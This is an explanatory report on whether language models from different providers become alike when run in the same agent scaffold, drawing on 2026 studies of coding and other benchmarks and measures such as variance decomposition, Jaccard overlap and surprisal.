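# Behavioral convergence of different models run inside the same agent scaffold

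## What a scaffold is, and three ways agents can become alike

An AI agent is a language model combined with a program that lets it work through a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or using a browser. The model only turns text into more text. The program sends it the task, carries out the actions its output requests, returns the results and ends the run. Researchers call this program a harness, a framework or, as in this report, a scaffold. The same model in two scaffolds counts as two agents.

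Many scaffolds accept models from several providers, the companies that train or serve models. Suppose a software team has one provider's model write a code change, a second provider's model review it and a third provider's model test it. The team pays for three providers because it expects one model to catch another's mistakes. But the team may not get three independent checks, because all three models run in the same scaffold, with the same standing instructions, tools and code for shortening their history when a session grows long.

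*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes the scaffold as a layer between the model and its environment that converts incoming information into a format the model can read and the model's output into actions. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), which compares five scaffolds on medical tasks, formally defines a scaffold as three procedures, C, U and T, that operate on a state consisting of the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. At each step, C builds a context from the state, and the model samples an action from a probability distribution that depends on that context. U then executes the action, collects the result and updates the state, and T checks whether to stop. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the context that C builds.

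### One task through the loop

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) follows Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding scaffold, through an example in which a user asks it to fix a type error in main.py. The example ends at the trimming step below. The last row comes from the paper's general description of the loop.

| Step | What happens | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Codex places its system prompt (the standing instructions) and descriptions of its tools alongside the user's request | Scaffold |
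| First output | The model requests a shell command that prints main.py | Model, within the tools on offer |
| Execution | Codex runs the command and adds the file's contents to the history | Scaffold |
| Second output | The model places the fault on line 42 and requests a patch | Model |
| Execution | Codex applies the patch and adds a confirmation | Scaffold |
| Third output | The model requests a run of the tests | Model |
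| Trimming | The long test output pushes the history past a threshold, and a summary replaces the history | Scaffold for the timing and the summarizing instructions, model for the wording |
| Stop | The model replies without requesting a tool, and Codex shows the reply to the user | Model, unless a limit in the scaffold comes first |

The right-hand column understates the scaffold's influence. The system prompt that Codex uses with GPT-5 is several hundred lines long and includes an instruction to search files with a program called rg because it is faster than the alternatives. The model chooses which search command to run, but any model that follows this prompt will use rg.

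Stopping rules also differ between scaffolds. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a research prototype with an 18-line loop. Ark's model ends the run by requesting an explicit "finish" action, and the number of iterations is capped. SuperCoder, the scaffold in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), stops when the model requests no tool, when the run reaches its turn limit, or after 30 minutes.

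Scaffolds also differ in how much they let the model decide. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding scaffolds to find what determines the next step in each. In nine of them, the model selects the tools and steers the exploration. Agentless and AutoCodeRover fix the order of the stages in code and call the model at set points. In Prometheus, the model picks tools within a stage, and code controls the moves between stages. Aider gives the model no tools and leaves searching and file selection to the user. Two models have fewer chances to diverge in Agentless than in OpenCode, but Rombaut ran no agents and so could not check whether they act more alike.

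OpenCode is the most popular scaffold in Rombaut's sample, with about 135,000 GitHub stars in April 2026, against 70,000 for OpenHands and 4,000 for mini-SWE-agent. Stars work as bookmarks, so they measure attention better than use. In March 2026 OpenCode advertised support for more than 75 providers and over 5 million developers a month, and Amplifying's *OpenCode*, a third-party tracking page, gave 7.5 million for June 7. Goose, from Block, also takes models from many providers. Tirmazi and colleagues list Goose, OpenCode, Claude Code and Gemini CLI among the scaffolds that share Codex's core loop.

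mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command shell, is more important than its star count suggests. Its main users are researchers who want to compare models under equal conditions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the research institute Epoch AI recommends it for that purpose. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used it to run Gemini, Claude, Kimi, GLM and Inkling models on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revised benchmark of long coding tasks.

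### Three separate claims

"A shared scaffold makes models alike" can mean any of the following:

- The scaffold changes behavior: the same model takes different steps, or gets a different score, in another scaffold.
- The scaffold narrows differences: two models lie closer together in this scaffold than they do elsewhere.
- The scaffold makes failures coincide: two models in it fail the same tasks more often than chance would produce.

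The team with three providers depends most on the last of these, because a reviewer that fails on the same tasks as the author adds little. People often cite evidence for one of these claims to support another, and a few invented pass rates show why this is a mistake. Two models, X and Y, attempt the same 100 tasks in three scaffolds.

| Tasks solved out of 100 | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Scaffold C |
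|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40 | 70 | 79 |
| Model Y | 60 | 90 | 81 |

Moving from scaffold A to scaffold B adds 30 points to each model's score, which is a very large scaffold effect. The gap between the models stays at 20 points, so their scores have not converged. In scaffold C the gap shrinks to two points, so the scores have converged, but the failures may not have. X fails 21 tasks there and Y fails 19. Y's failures could all be among X's, or the two models could fail entirely different tasks. Failures can also overlap when scores are far apart. In scaffold A, all 40 of Y's failures could be among X's 60, in which case Y solves every task that X solves.

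Real scaffolds can also make models differ more. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four scaffolds and found that one tripled the score gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each combination of model and scaffold ran only once on 15 tasks, so a single task could change a score by almost seven percentage points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed results from 22 agent benchmarks, reports that the choice of scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score.

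Different agents can fail on the same task for reasons unrelated to the scaffold, most simply because some tasks are hard for every model. A common-mode failure is narrower, because something the agents share causes them to fail. Dan and colleagues found a clear case. Two scaffolds, OpenCode and Pi, gave agents a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grading software used. In 13 runs, an agent rebuilt a component with the scaffold's copy, and the grader then crashed and recorded a failure. Under OpenCode, this happened to all three models tested, in two runs each. These crashes accounted for very few of the failures overall, but changing provider would not have prevented them.

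### Splitting a result into parts

To separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, researchers run every model in every scaffold and split each score into parts. Wang and colleagues write the score of model m in scaffold h on run r as

score = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m,h) + ε(m,h,r)

Here μ is the average over all scores. The model effect α(m) is the model's average minus μ, and the scaffold effect β(h) is the scaffold's average minus μ. The interaction γ(m,h) is the pair's average minus the sum of μ, α(m) and β(h), so it measures how well the model and scaffold fit each other. The last term, ε, is run-to-run noise, the difference between one run's score and the average over all runs of the same agent.

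In the invented table μ is 70. X averages 63 and Y averages 77, so the model effects are −7 and +7. The scaffold averages are 50, 80 and 80, so the scaffold effects are −20, +10 and +10. Without an interaction, X in scaffold C would score 70 − 7 + 10 = 73. It scores 79, so the interaction there is +6. The sizes of the parts can be compared by summing each part's squared effects over the six cells.

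| Part | Values | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | X −7, Y +7 | 294 | 18% |
| Scaffold | A −20, B +10, C +10 | 1,200 | 75% |
| Interaction | X −3, −3, +6; Y +3, +3, −6 | 108 | 7% |
| Total | | 1,602 | 100% |

The scaffold effect accounts for three quarters of the variation but doesn't change the gap between the models, because it raises or lowers both by the same amount. The model effects alone would put Y 14 points ahead in every scaffold. The interaction adds 6 points to that lead in A and B and subtracts 12 in C, which leaves gaps of 20, 20 and 2. All the convergence in this example therefore comes from the interaction, which is the smallest of the three parts, and a large scaffold effect is no evidence of convergence.

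Hardy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to rankings. A scaffold that shifts every score equally doesn't change the models' order, but an interaction between model and scaffold can reverse it. They add that this interaction is measurement error if the test is meant to rank models, but part of what the test should find if it is meant to help someone choose a complete agent to deploy.

Zhang and colleagues measure the variance across scaffolds with the model held fixed, and the variance across models with the scaffold held fixed. The variance across models directly measures convergence. In the invented table, it is 100 in scaffolds A and B and 1 in C, a difference that averaging hides. Wang and colleagues prove that the average variance across scaffolds exceeds the average variance across models exactly when the scaffold effect outweighs the model effect, because the interaction contributes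 equally to both averages.

Published estimates of how much variation comes from the model and how much from the scaffold look inconsistent because the studies divided up different quantities. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five scaffolds, three times each, and attributed 58% of the variation in average scores to the model, 12% to the scaffold, 12% to the interaction between them and 18% to noise. Averaging removes differences between tasks and cancels much of the noise. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds and divided up the variation in single pass-or-fail outcomes. They attributed 2.7% to the model, 0.3% to the scaffold and 0.4% to the interaction, while 32% came from differences between tasks and 65% was unexplained. Excluding tasks and noise, the scaffold and its interaction with the model account for about 29% of the remaining variation in Wang and colleagues'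 medical study and about 20% in Dan and colleagues' coding study.

Separating noise from other effects requires repeated runs. Hardy and colleagues point out that agent leaderboards seldom include more than one run of the same model in the same scaffold on the same task. With only one run, it is impossible to tell whether a failure reflects bad luck or a poor fit between the model, scaffold and task.

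### Measuring shared failures

Sorting the tasks into four groups shows whether two agents fail on the same ones. Suppose the two models both fail on the same 15 tasks in scaffold C.

| | Y fails | Y passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X fails | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| X passes | 4 | 75 | 79 |
| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

Jaccard overlap is the number of tasks that both agents fail divided by the number that at least one fails, which here is 15 / (15 + 6 + 4) = 0.60. It ranges from 0, when the agents share no failures, to 1, when they fail exactly the same tasks.

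The odds ratio is Y's odds of failing where X fails divided by Y's odds of failing where X passes. The first odds are 15 to 6, or 2.5, and the second are 4 to 75, or about 0.053. The odds ratio is therefore (15 × 75) / (6 × 4), or about 46.9. A ratio of 1 would mean that Y is equally likely to fail whether X fails or passes.

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no outcomes. Here it is (15 × 75 − 6 × 4) / √(21 × 79 × 19 × 81) = 0.69. Phi is 0 when the failures have no association and negative when the agents tend to fail different tasks.

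The baseline for all of these measures is chance. If failures were independent, failure rates of 0.21 and 0.19 would produce about 4 shared failures in 100 tasks (0.21 × 0.19 ≈ 0.04). Other counts from scaffolds A and C show how differently the measures behave.

| Case | Shared failures | Jaccard | Phi | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, no shared failures | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| C, chance level | 4 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
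| C, as in the table above | 15 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 46.9 |
| C, as many as possible | 19 | 0.90 | 0.94 | no finite value |
| A, chance level | 24 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| A, as many as possible | 40 | 0.67 | 0.67 | no finite value |

Jaccard overlap rises with the failure rate, even when agents fail independently. Two independent agents score 0.11 in scaffold C and 0.32 in scaffold A because they fail more tasks in A, so a Jaccard figure is hard to interpret without the failure rates. It also depends on whether one compares failures or successes. In the same table, the failed tasks give 15 / 25 = 0.60 and the solved tasks give 75 / 85 = 0.88. Phi and the odds ratio are the same either way, but phi cannot reach 1 when the two agents fail at different rates. In scaffold A its maximum is 0.67, even though Y fails only on tasks that X also fails. The odds ratio has no such ceiling, but it breaks down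 when one of the groups is empty and is unstable when one is nearly empty.

In the coding study, Dan and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.3, on 642 tasks in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and Pi. It failed 28 tasks in the first and 22 in the second, a difference of less than one percentage point. Their counts imply that it failed only 7 tasks in both, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.16, a phi of 0.25 and an odds ratio of 13. Chance alone would have produced about one shared failure. The failures are therefore correlated, but of the 43 tasks the model failed at least once, it failed 36 in only one scaffold.

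We cannot tell from these data whether the scaffold determined which tasks GLM-5.3 could solve, because each combination had only one counted attempt per task. The model might have failed different tasks on a second attempt in the same scaffold. A rerun baseline, which computes the same measure between two runs of an unchanged agent, would settle this. Suppose that GLM-5.3 also failed 22 tasks on a second run in Pi. If the two Pi runs shared only about 7 failures, switching scaffolds would have made no detectable difference to which tasks it failed. If they shared 20, the scaffold would have mattered a great deal.

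The same baseline applies when comparing different models in one scaffold, for both their steps and their failures. If models from two providers overlap at 0.60, and one of them also overlaps with its own rerun at 0.60, switching to the other model adds no more variety than rerunning the same one, even though 0.60 seems to leave plenty of room for independent judgment.

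## How tools, loop rules and context limits shape an agent's steps

A scaffold can affect a model's choices by enforcing rules or offering options. Rules should make different models' steps more alike because they apply to every model, as when a scaffold ends every run after 250 steps. Options leave room for models to differ. If a scaffold offers a file-search tool, for example, one model may use it constantly and another never.

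### The tool menu

mini-SWE-agent has only its command shell, while Claude Code and OpenCode add separate tools for working with files, as *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) notes. In a shell, the model decides how to make an edit. It can run a text-replacement command, write a short script or overwrite the whole file. A dedicated editing tool fixes the method and the form of the result, and the model still decides which file to change, what to change in it and when. If the scaffold keeps the shell alongside the new tools, the model can bypass them, so the longer menu adds choices and removes none.

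*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) identifies some tool features that help every model family, such as edits tied to line numbers and a display of what changed after each edit. The families' other preferences differ, and no single set of tools suits them all. Models that solve the same share of tasks can still reach their solutions in different ways.

Scaffolds also differ in how many tool calls (requests for the scaffold to carry out an action) a model can make in one step. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five Qwen models from Alibaba and five DeepSeek models in two scaffolds on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of bug reports and other issues from real software projects. mini-SWE-agent held the models to roughly one call per step, while OpenCode let them make several. The table gives averages per task, with each family listed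 from weakest to strongest.

| Model | Steps, mini-SWE-agent | Steps, OpenCode | Tool calls, mini-SWE-agent | Tool calls, OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 31 | 36 | 30 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 90 | 38 | 88 | 57 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 58 | 38 | 56 | 61 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 54 | 36 | 52 | 65 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 44 | 37 | 42 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18 | 9 | 16 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | 36 | 15 | 35 |
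| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59 | 75 | 57 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 89 | 72 | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62 | 32 | 60 | 70 |

All five Qwen models average 36 to 38 steps in OpenCode, compared with 31 to 90 in mini-SWE-agent. But the stronger Qwen models make more tool calls per step in OpenCode, and the DeepSeek models' average step counts vary slightly more in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

OpenCode made one pair of models from different providers more alike than they were in mini-SWE-agent, and another pair much less alike. The strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are 18 steps apart in mini-SWE-agent and 5 apart in OpenCode, and their gap in tool calls falls from 18 to 2. The gap between Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 grows from 10 steps to 52. These figures are averages over 300 tasks, and two models with equal averages can still take very different steps on each task.

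### Planning lists, skills and subagents

Hu and colleagues then built NanoHarness, a scaffold that starts from mini-SWE-agent and adds one component at a time. They ran it with the strongest model of each family on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent rebuilds a program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves. The components were:

- four file tools, for reading, writing, editing and finding files;
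- a to-do list that the model can update, with reminders when it goes stale;
- "skills", which are written procedures that the model can load when it needs them;
- context compression, which shortens the history;
- subagents, which are separate runs of the model that take on part of the task and report back. One set had general roles such as code generation, and another had roles designed for ProgramBench, such as comparing the new program's output with the original's.

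Each cell below gives Qwen3.7-Max first and DeepSeek-V4-Pro second.

| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Steps | Tool calls | Change in score, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 104 / 142 | 104 / 182 | (scores 42.9 / 45.1) |
| File tools | 106 / 164 | 121 / 204 | +4.6 / +3.5 |
| To-do list | 102 / 141 | 104 / 184 | small gains |
| Skills | 109 / 148 | 109 / 179 | gains, larger for DeepSeek |
| Context compression | 62 / 54 | 62 / 57 | −4.9 / −3.9 |
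| General subagents | 99 / 170 | 157 / 332 | losses |
| Task-specific subagents | 141 / 190 | 225 / 315 | +5.9 / +4.5 |
| Everything | 134 / 204 | 241 / 334 | +7.4 / +6.2 |

The to-do list barely changed how many steps either model took, while task-specific subagents more than doubled Qwen's tool calls. DeepSeek took 37% more steps than Qwen in plain mini-SWE-agent and 52% more with every component added, although its lead in tool calls shrank from 75% to 39%. Only context compression brought both counts close together, by cutting both models' runs short, and it lowered their scores. Two models on one benchmark can't establish a general pattern, but here the added components left most of the difference between the models intact.

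Hu and colleagues also counted how often Qwen3.7-Max ran the original program to study its behavior. In mini-SWE-agent, the model sometimes ran the program far too often and sometimes hardly at all. NanoHarness reduced both extremes. On a task to rebuild the program jq, the count fell from 133 to 43 and the share of tests passed rose from 25% to 68%. On another, calcurse, the count rose from 3 to 45 and the share from 62% to 75%. Hu and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, but the distribution over all tasks shifted in the same direction. NanoHarness made Qwen more consistent from task to task, but they don't report whether it also brought DeepSeek's habits closer to Qwen's.

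Models given the same option to delegate can differ widely in how often they use it. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, one scaffold let models start subagents. Claude Fable 5 did so in 89% of its runs and started an average of 4.9 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B did so in 12–13% of runs and averaged 0.2 to 0.4 per task. This difference would not have appeared in a scaffold without subagents.

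Planning tools also affect models differently. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that on SWE-bench, planning shortened the runs of stronger models, mainly because they checked less after an edit. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, planning changed the cost of running Nemotron-3 550B by 3.6% and Mistral-Medium-3.5 by about 40%.

### Errors and retries

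When an action fails, the scaffold determines what the model sees. It can pass on the raw error, shorten it, add advice or hide it. It can also check an action beforehand and refuse to run it. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared matched runs of the same models in different scaffolds and found that models start almost all repairs themselves, but that the outcome often depended on whether the scaffold returned the failure in a form the model could use. Models that made more errors gained more from a scaffold that caught them, as Kimi did in the openJiuwen scaffold. Such a scaffold could therefore narrow the gap between models that make many errors and models that make few.

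A scaffold can remove some of an agent's choices by refusing certain actions. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) describes a scaffold for ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments, that blocks invalid actions and repeated actions that have no effect. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made these errors in none of 241 tasks with the checks on, and in 30 with them off. The version without the checks ran only once, and the result is partly built in because the checks block the errors being counted. For the same reason, any model in that scaffold would score close to zero on these errors, however often it attempted them.

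In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) built and tested Yuj, a scaffold with a milder rule. A detector checks the record of the run for fixed patterns, such as a command that keeps failing with the same error or repeated reading without an edit. When it finds one, the scaffold inserts a message that points out the repetition and tells the model to do something else. The model can ignore the message, but two models stuck in the same way get the same prompt at the same point, and neither has to notice the problem on its own.

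### Trimming old context

Each step adds commands, file contents and test output to the history, but the model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. The window is measured in tokens, which are short chunks of text. Scaffolds handle a full window in several ways. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes fixed rules that mask old tool results, separate models that select what to remove, and agents trained to manage their own context. The model chooses what to remove when the agent manages its own context, but not under a fixed rule.

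Lewis tested a fixed rule for shortening old tool results. In the control condition, Yuj showed the model the whole conversation and ended the run when the conversation filled the context window. In the treatment condition, Yuj applied the rule once the prompt reached half the window. The newest four results stayed complete. Older ones kept only their beginning and end, and the allowed length halved each time a result's age doubled. In one run, a result of 26,684 characters shrank to 512. The treatment also included the repetition detector and a few safeguards against predictable command errors.

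Lewis developed the settings on Qwen3.6, froze them and ran the same package on three more models. Each attempted the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes in Python projects, with a 20,480-token context window and a 480-second limit.

| Model | Tasks solved, full conversation | Tasks solved, treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 43 | 72 |
| Qwen3.8 | 32 | 54 |
| Devstral | 22 | 53 |
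| Nemotron | 16 | 25 |

All four models solved more tasks with the treatment, although Nemotron's gain could plausibly be chance (p = 0.06). The benefit depended on the small context window. With 43,008 tokens, Qwen3.6 went from 76 tasks to 87, but with 262,144 tokens it solved 102 without the treatment and 101 with it. Each model ran once per task in each condition, so the experiment doesn't show how much results vary between reruns. The treatment combined trimming and the detector, so Lewis can't say how much each contributed to the gain.

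The gap between the best and worst models grew from 27 tasks in the control condition to 47 under the treatment. Devstral and Qwen3.8 did converge, from 10 tasks apart to 1, but Nemotron fell further behind. The overall gap probably grew because a context window with no trimming keeps every model's score low. Many control runs ended before the model had edited anything, and Qwen3.6 took about 3,300 turns in total in the control condition and about 6,500 under the treatment. Once the runs could continue, the stronger models could extend their lead.

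*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* supports this reading. Without context management, the number of SWE-bench runs still going fell sharply, and the median length was 20 to 30 turns for all four models tested. Context management let the runs continue without changing their behavior much. The similar run lengths therefore reflected a shared limit and are weak evidence of how the models would have behaved with more room.

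NanoHarness seems to contradict this, because its compression shortened runs by 41% for Qwen and 62% for DeepSeek. The difference probably depends on whether the window ever filled up. In plain mini-SWE-agent, the average prompt was about 38,000 tokens per step for Qwen and 71,000 for DeepSeek, far below the 350,000 tokens that NanoHarness allowed, so compression could add little usable room. But one of its rules replaces oversized tool outputs with a short preview and a file path even when the window isn't full. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to lost requirements and debugging details.

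How a model manages its own context depends partly on the information the scaffold supplies. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026), agents could archive old material and retrieve it later, and a dashboard listed what they had. Without the dashboard, they archived too much and retrieved far less. Replacing the agent's choices with a fixed rule hurt performance more than rewording the interface did.

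Trimming can also affect what a model predicts about its surroundings. In *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, Yi and Song (2026) kept the model, task and environment fixed and changed only the scaffold. During each run, they traced the model's future decisions and its "beliefs", meaning the environment state it predicted. They separated differences that the interface caused immediately from those that built up over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and their own benchmark, the same model's beliefs diverged substantially between scaffolds. This divergence often did not show in the final pass or fail result, and it could lead to different actions later. Their remedy gives the model evidence that the scaffold had hidden or compressed, and aligns its beliefs across scaffolds.

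If missing evidence can change one model's predictions, it could also lead models from two providers to the same mistake. Suppose a scaffold cuts the one line of a test log that explains a failure. Neither model would see the line, and both could blame the same wrong cause. Yi and Song did not test this because they compared scaffolds with the model held fixed.

### Limits and stopping rules

A limit on time or turns matters only for runs that reach it. Hu and colleagues allowed 250 steps per task on SWE-bench Pro. On ProgramBench they cut the usual 1,000 steps to 300 to save money, and in all cases they stopped any command after three minutes and any task after six hours. Under a 300-step cap, models that would otherwise take 400 and 900 steps both stop at 300, so their recorded run lengths are identical. The model still determines how the available steps are used. A cap can also put a model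 that explores for a long time before editing at a disadvantage, since it may run out of steps with nothing to submit.

Below the limit, most scaffolds let the model decide when it has finished. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares five scaffolds on small models. Two of them, OpenCode and Goose, accept the model's decision without checking the work. A third, Mingbird, also runs executable checks, so a model that tends to declare success too early can do so in OpenCode but has its claim tested in Mingbird. All five scaffolds end a run when its time is up, and mini-SWE-agent also stops any single command after 120 seconds.

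*From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can also change how a model fails without changing how often it fails. GLM acted too early in one scaffold and did not act at all in another.

### Swapping the whole scaffold or the whole model

*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of complete scaffolds. It covers 64,380 public runs on SWE-bench Verified by 126 agents built from 43 scaffolds. Most of the runs came from developers' submissions to a leaderboard, so the data are observational. To compare scaffolds with different tools, Ma and colleagues sorted each action by purpose, such as exploration, editing or testing. A shell search and a call to a dedicated search tool both count as exploration.

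The researchers compared runs of Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in eight scaffolds each, and of GPT-4o in six. For each measure of behavior, they ranked the runs and computed η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in ranks that the choice of scaffold accounts for. By convention, 0.14 counts as large. Across 27 tests, nine per model, η² ranged from 0.17 to 0.90. The median was 0.78 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they paired runs of the same model on the same task in different scaffolds, 85% to 95% of the comparisons showed a clear difference, so task difficulty doesn't explain the result.

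To measure the effect of the model, they used 33 models that had all run in mini-SWE-agent. They then grouped agents by the shape of their runs and compared the effects of the model and the scaffold within each group. The last column counts the comparisons in which the scaffold explained more than the model.

| Shape of run | Median turns | Scaffold, median η² | Model, median η² | Scaffold larger |
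|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, exploring throughout | 44 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 6 of 18 |
| Moderate, some early exploration | 37 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 6 of 9 |
| Moderate, with varied actions | 40 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 17 of 18 |
| Short, exploring first | 14 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 15 of 18 |

A fifth group, of short and simple runs, had too few agents to compare. Overall, the scaffold explained more than the model in 44 of 63 comparisons, but in the long exploratory group the model explained more in 12 of 18. Ma and colleagues suggest that the scaffolds in this group already support long, deliberate runs, so the remaining differences depend on the quality of the model's reasoning. A simple scaffold can leave models a lot of room to behave differently. In mini-SWE-agent, weak models finished after a short series of steps, while strong models often went past 40 turns.

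The comparison is limited because it measures the effect of the model only in mini-SWE-agent and between model families, while it measures the effect of the scaffold across designs that differ in tools, prompts and workflow at once. It shows that scaffolds change behavior, the first of the three claims distinguished earlier. Testing whether a scaffold narrows the differences between models would require many models in each scaffold, and 36 of the scaffolds in the data appear with only one model family.

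For each of 119 agents, Ma and colleagues calculated how strongly shorter runs were associated with solved tasks. Shorter runs did better for 111 agents and worse for 4, but the strength of the link varied widely. The scaffold explains 64% of that variation and model family explains 10%. The abstract gives these figures as shares of the variance between agents "for mean turns", which is easy to misread as variance in run length itself.

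Some of the 64% may reflect noise, because there are 43 scaffold labels for only 119 agents. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the scaffold labels at random, the labels still explained 33% on average, and more than 45% in 5% of shuffles. The 64% is well above chance (its 95% interval runs from 52% to 81%), but its gap over the 10% for model family overstates the scaffold's advantage, since six model families leave less room to fit noise.

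The shares of steps that agents spent exploring, editing and testing differed greatly between scaffolds, but the scaffold did not reliably explain whether a larger share of an activity went with success or failure. It also did not reliably explain the link between the raw error rate and success. Among 95 agents with a measurable link, a lower error rate went with success for 47 and a higher one for 48. For the share of steps spent on testing, the model family explained the direction of the link better than chance, but the scaffold did not.

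Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, measured the mix of actions more directly. They further trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which makes actions from successful attempts more likely. They ran the model before and after this training on 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and labeled each step as searching, editing, testing and so on. They compared the mixes of actions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits when two mixes are identical and 1 bit when they share no actions.

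For example, an agent that spends 70% of its steps searching, 20% editing and 10% testing differs by 0.16 bits from one that spends 30%, 20% and 50% on those actions. If two agents use only two actions, and one splits its steps evenly while the other splits them 56 to 44, they differ by 0.0026 bits.

The same version of the model differed by 0.17 to 0.35 bits between any two of four scaffolds: OpenHands, Qwen Code, SWE-agent and a minimal one. Within the same scaffold, the versions before and after training differed by at most 0.0029 bits. The smallest difference between scaffolds was at least 59 times the largest difference between versions.

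This ratio is weak evidence about models from different providers. Both versions come from the same Qwen3-8B checkpoint, and the extra training raised the share of tasks solved by less than one percentage point on average. Two nearly identical models would act alike in any scaffold. The two versions also solved only about 4% to 10% of tasks in these four scaffolds, so the action mixes mostly describe failed attempts. Some of the difference between scaffolds also comes from the tools they provide, since a model can't use a planning tool that its scaffold lacks.

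Le and colleagues also ran a model from another provider, ByteDance's Seed-Coder-8B, but compared only its scores, not its actions. All 1,000 of its runs in OpenHands and all 1,000 in Qwen Code ended in a scaffold error and produced no code change. Qwen3-8B hit the same error in 61 of 1,000 runs in OpenHands and 287 of 999 in Qwen Code.

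## How shared prompts and answer formats narrow what models say

A scaffold affects what a model writes as well as the steps it takes. It places the same system prompt before every task, and it usually accepts an action only if the model writes it in a fixed format. Both can make models from different providers produce more similar text, but in different ways.

A model samples each token from probabilities that depend on all the text before it, including the system prompt. Suppose the prompt includes instructions to keep explanations short and to run the tests before finishing. Without them, model A writes long explanations and usually runs the tests, while model B writes short ones and seldom runs the tests. The instructions make short explanations and test runs more likely for both models, so the two behave more alike. They can still differ on anything the prompt doesn't mention, such as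 which file to inspect first, and they can move apart if one follows an instruction that the other ignores.

A required answer format leaves models fewer ways to differ. A model that reports a bug in prose chooses what to mention first, how much to explain and how many possible causes to list. If the scaffold instead requires JSON, a text format that pairs names with values, with one field for the file and one for the line number, only the values can vary. Two models that would have written different paragraphs then give identical replies if they pick the same file and line, even if the format has no effect on which line each model picks.

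### The same question in plain text and in JSON

A format can also change the answer itself. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave each model 31 short prompts, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", four times each. The baseline prompt asked for a one-word reply. The other conditions asked for the word in a structured data format (JSON, XML, YAML or CSV) or in square brackets. Because the baseline already ruled out free text, the experiment isolates the format's effect on word choice.

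Parikh measured diversity with surprisal, which is higher when fewer of the other 43 models' answers match a given answer. If a share p of them match, the surprisal is −log₂ p bits, so an answer matched by half of them scores 1 bit and one matched by a twentieth scores 4.3. Parikh compared answers only with others in the same format, JSON or plain.

Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in plain text to 1.58 in JSON, which means the typical answer went from matching about 29% of the other models' answers to matching about 33%. The average drop is small because many models already gave common answers in plain text. Claude Opus 4.8's surprisal fell by 0.16 bits, while that of DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the most distinctive models, fell by 1.31 bits, from 2.63 to 1.32. Only six of the 44 models changed by more than chance could explain, and all six moved toward the common answers.

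Surprisal could fall because models converge on the same word or because each model repeats itself more. The evidence favors convergence. In four attempts at a prompt, a model gave about 1.7 different words in plain text and about 1.6 in JSON. The models varied their answers almost as much in JSON, but they more often gave the word that other models also favored. In 28 of the 31 categories, the most common answer was the same in both conditions, and JSON made it more common.

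The effect depended on the format. The table shows changes only for models that produced the format correctly at least 90% of the time.

| Format | Change in average surprisal, bits | Share of "Pick a word" answers that were "serendipity" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | (baseline) | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09, not significant | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09, not significant | 52% |
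| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% |

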